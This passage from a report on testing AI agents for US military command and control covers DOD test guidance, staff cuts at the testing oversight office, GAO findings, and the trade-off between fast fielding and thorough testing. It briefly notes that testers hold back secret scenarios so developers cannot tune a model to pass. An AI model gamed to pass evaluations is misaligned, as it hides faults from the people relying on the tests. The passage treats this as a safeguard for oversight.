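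The parallel with medical devices works less well for memory, because a device's maker decides when to change it, while an agent's memory can change during every run without anybody deciding to change it. A military plan would therefore need limits on behaviour as well as a list of permitted changes. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that methods borrowed from medicine work for agents in command and control.

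### US test policy and the people to carry it out

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. In 2025 the department followed it with two guidebooks on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. The office responsible for developmental testing describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging" in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

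The Pentagon now has fewer people to apply this guidance. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which issued the 2024 manual, independently oversees the testing of major weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop work the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year and make the office more efficient.

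Staffing has partly recovered, but unevenly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 45 authorised posts in January 2026. The cyber unit had nine posts, one fewer than before the cuts, while the unit for land and expeditionary warfare had five, down from 19. The number of weapon programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had ended or merged.

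GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing, although they also streamlined some processes. Staff said they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields where they lacked expertise. Scanlon (2026) notes in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a fielded weapon with an undetected fault. Scanlon also reports that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying new equipment. The Pentagon's central Responsible AI team was also understaffed, according to Oliverio's report on the October audit.

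Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts.

The Department of War promised rigorous testing when it launched Agent Network, but it did not name the testers or set a pass mark.

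### Whether slow testing is itself a risk

Pentagon leaders argue that excessive caution in buying equipment endangers troops. In a November 2025 speech reported by Scanlon, Hegseth said the Pentagon intended to accept more risk in procurement to reduce risk in operations. The January 2026 AI strategy applies similar reasoning. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, explains that the strategy counts testing and certification among possible "blockers" to remove. The strategy also requires monthly reports on how quickly each Pace-Setting Project, including Agent Network, deploys its technology.

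Lengthy testing can create risks of its own. While a new model waits for approval, a headquarters may have to keep using an older one that makes more mistakes or is easier to attack. A test that takes two years may also examine the system against a threat that no longer exists. But skipping or postponing tests shifts the risk of an untested failure to the people using the system and to anyone it might wrongly identify.

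If the naval pipeline takes ten seconds per run, 299 runs take only about 50 minutes. Most of the work is building realistic scenarios and judging the results. Experts who examined failed runs by civilian agents averaged 27 minutes per log, and at that rate people would need about 135 hours to review all 299. Testers can build the scenarios before a new model arrives and reuse many of them, provided they keep some secret so that developers cannot tune a model to pass. A team with those scenarios ready might meet the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models, but a team starting from nothing probably could not.

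The Pentagon accepts part of this case. It regards modernised testing as crucial to delivering equipment faster, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and testing in repeated short cycles. The department fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the August 2026 letter from Warren's office, the department had not yet addressed any of them.
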